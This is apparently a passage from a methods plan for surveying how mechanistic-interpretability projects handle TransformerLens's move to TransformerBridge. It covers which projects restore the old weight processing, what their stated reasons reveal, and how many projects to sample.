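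This is fairly easy to see in the code. The projects to count are those that have replaced `HookedTransformer.from_pretrained` with `TransformerBridge.boot_transformers`. Installing version 3 is not enough, because the old `HookedTransformer` class keeps working throughout the 3.x series. Projects that moved but restore the old processing will also call `enable_compatibility_mode()`. Projects that used `from_pretrained_no_processing` before the move should go in a separate group, because they had already chosen raw weights and the new default changes nothing for them. The count should exclude forks and course exercises.

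The share of projects that restore the old processing means little by itself, because only some analyses depend on that processing. Someone would have to read each project to see whether its analysis does.

| Type of project | If researchers understood the setting | If they accept any default | If they copy a common snippet |
|---|---|---|---|
| The result depends on the processing, as with older code for direct logit attribution | Most restore it or adapt their code | Few restore it | Many restore it |
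| The result doesn't depend on it, as when patching whole activations and comparing probabilities | Few restore it | Few restore it | Many restore it |

The difference between the two rows would indicate whether researchers know what the setting does. If 60% of the first group restored the old processing and 10% of the second did, researchers would seem to know. Equal shares, whether high or low, would suggest that they don't.

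Researchers' reasons could be found in code comments, commit messages, documentation or papers. "To match our earlier numbers" is a reason about compatibility, while "because our attribution code assumes centred weights" shows an understanding of the method. Many people with good reasons won't have written them down, so the count of stated reasons would be a minimum. Comments written by a coding agent are poor evidence of what the researcher thought, and should be counted separately where the commit history identifies the agent.

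A sample of 200 projects would be enough for a first look. If 30% of them restored the old processing, the margin of error would be about six percentage points either way, and somewhat larger within each group. An AI model could do the first sorting, and two people could independently check a random portion. Projects that still load models with the old class, on either version, would need to be counted separately, because the researchers who care most about their old numbers may be the last to stop using it.
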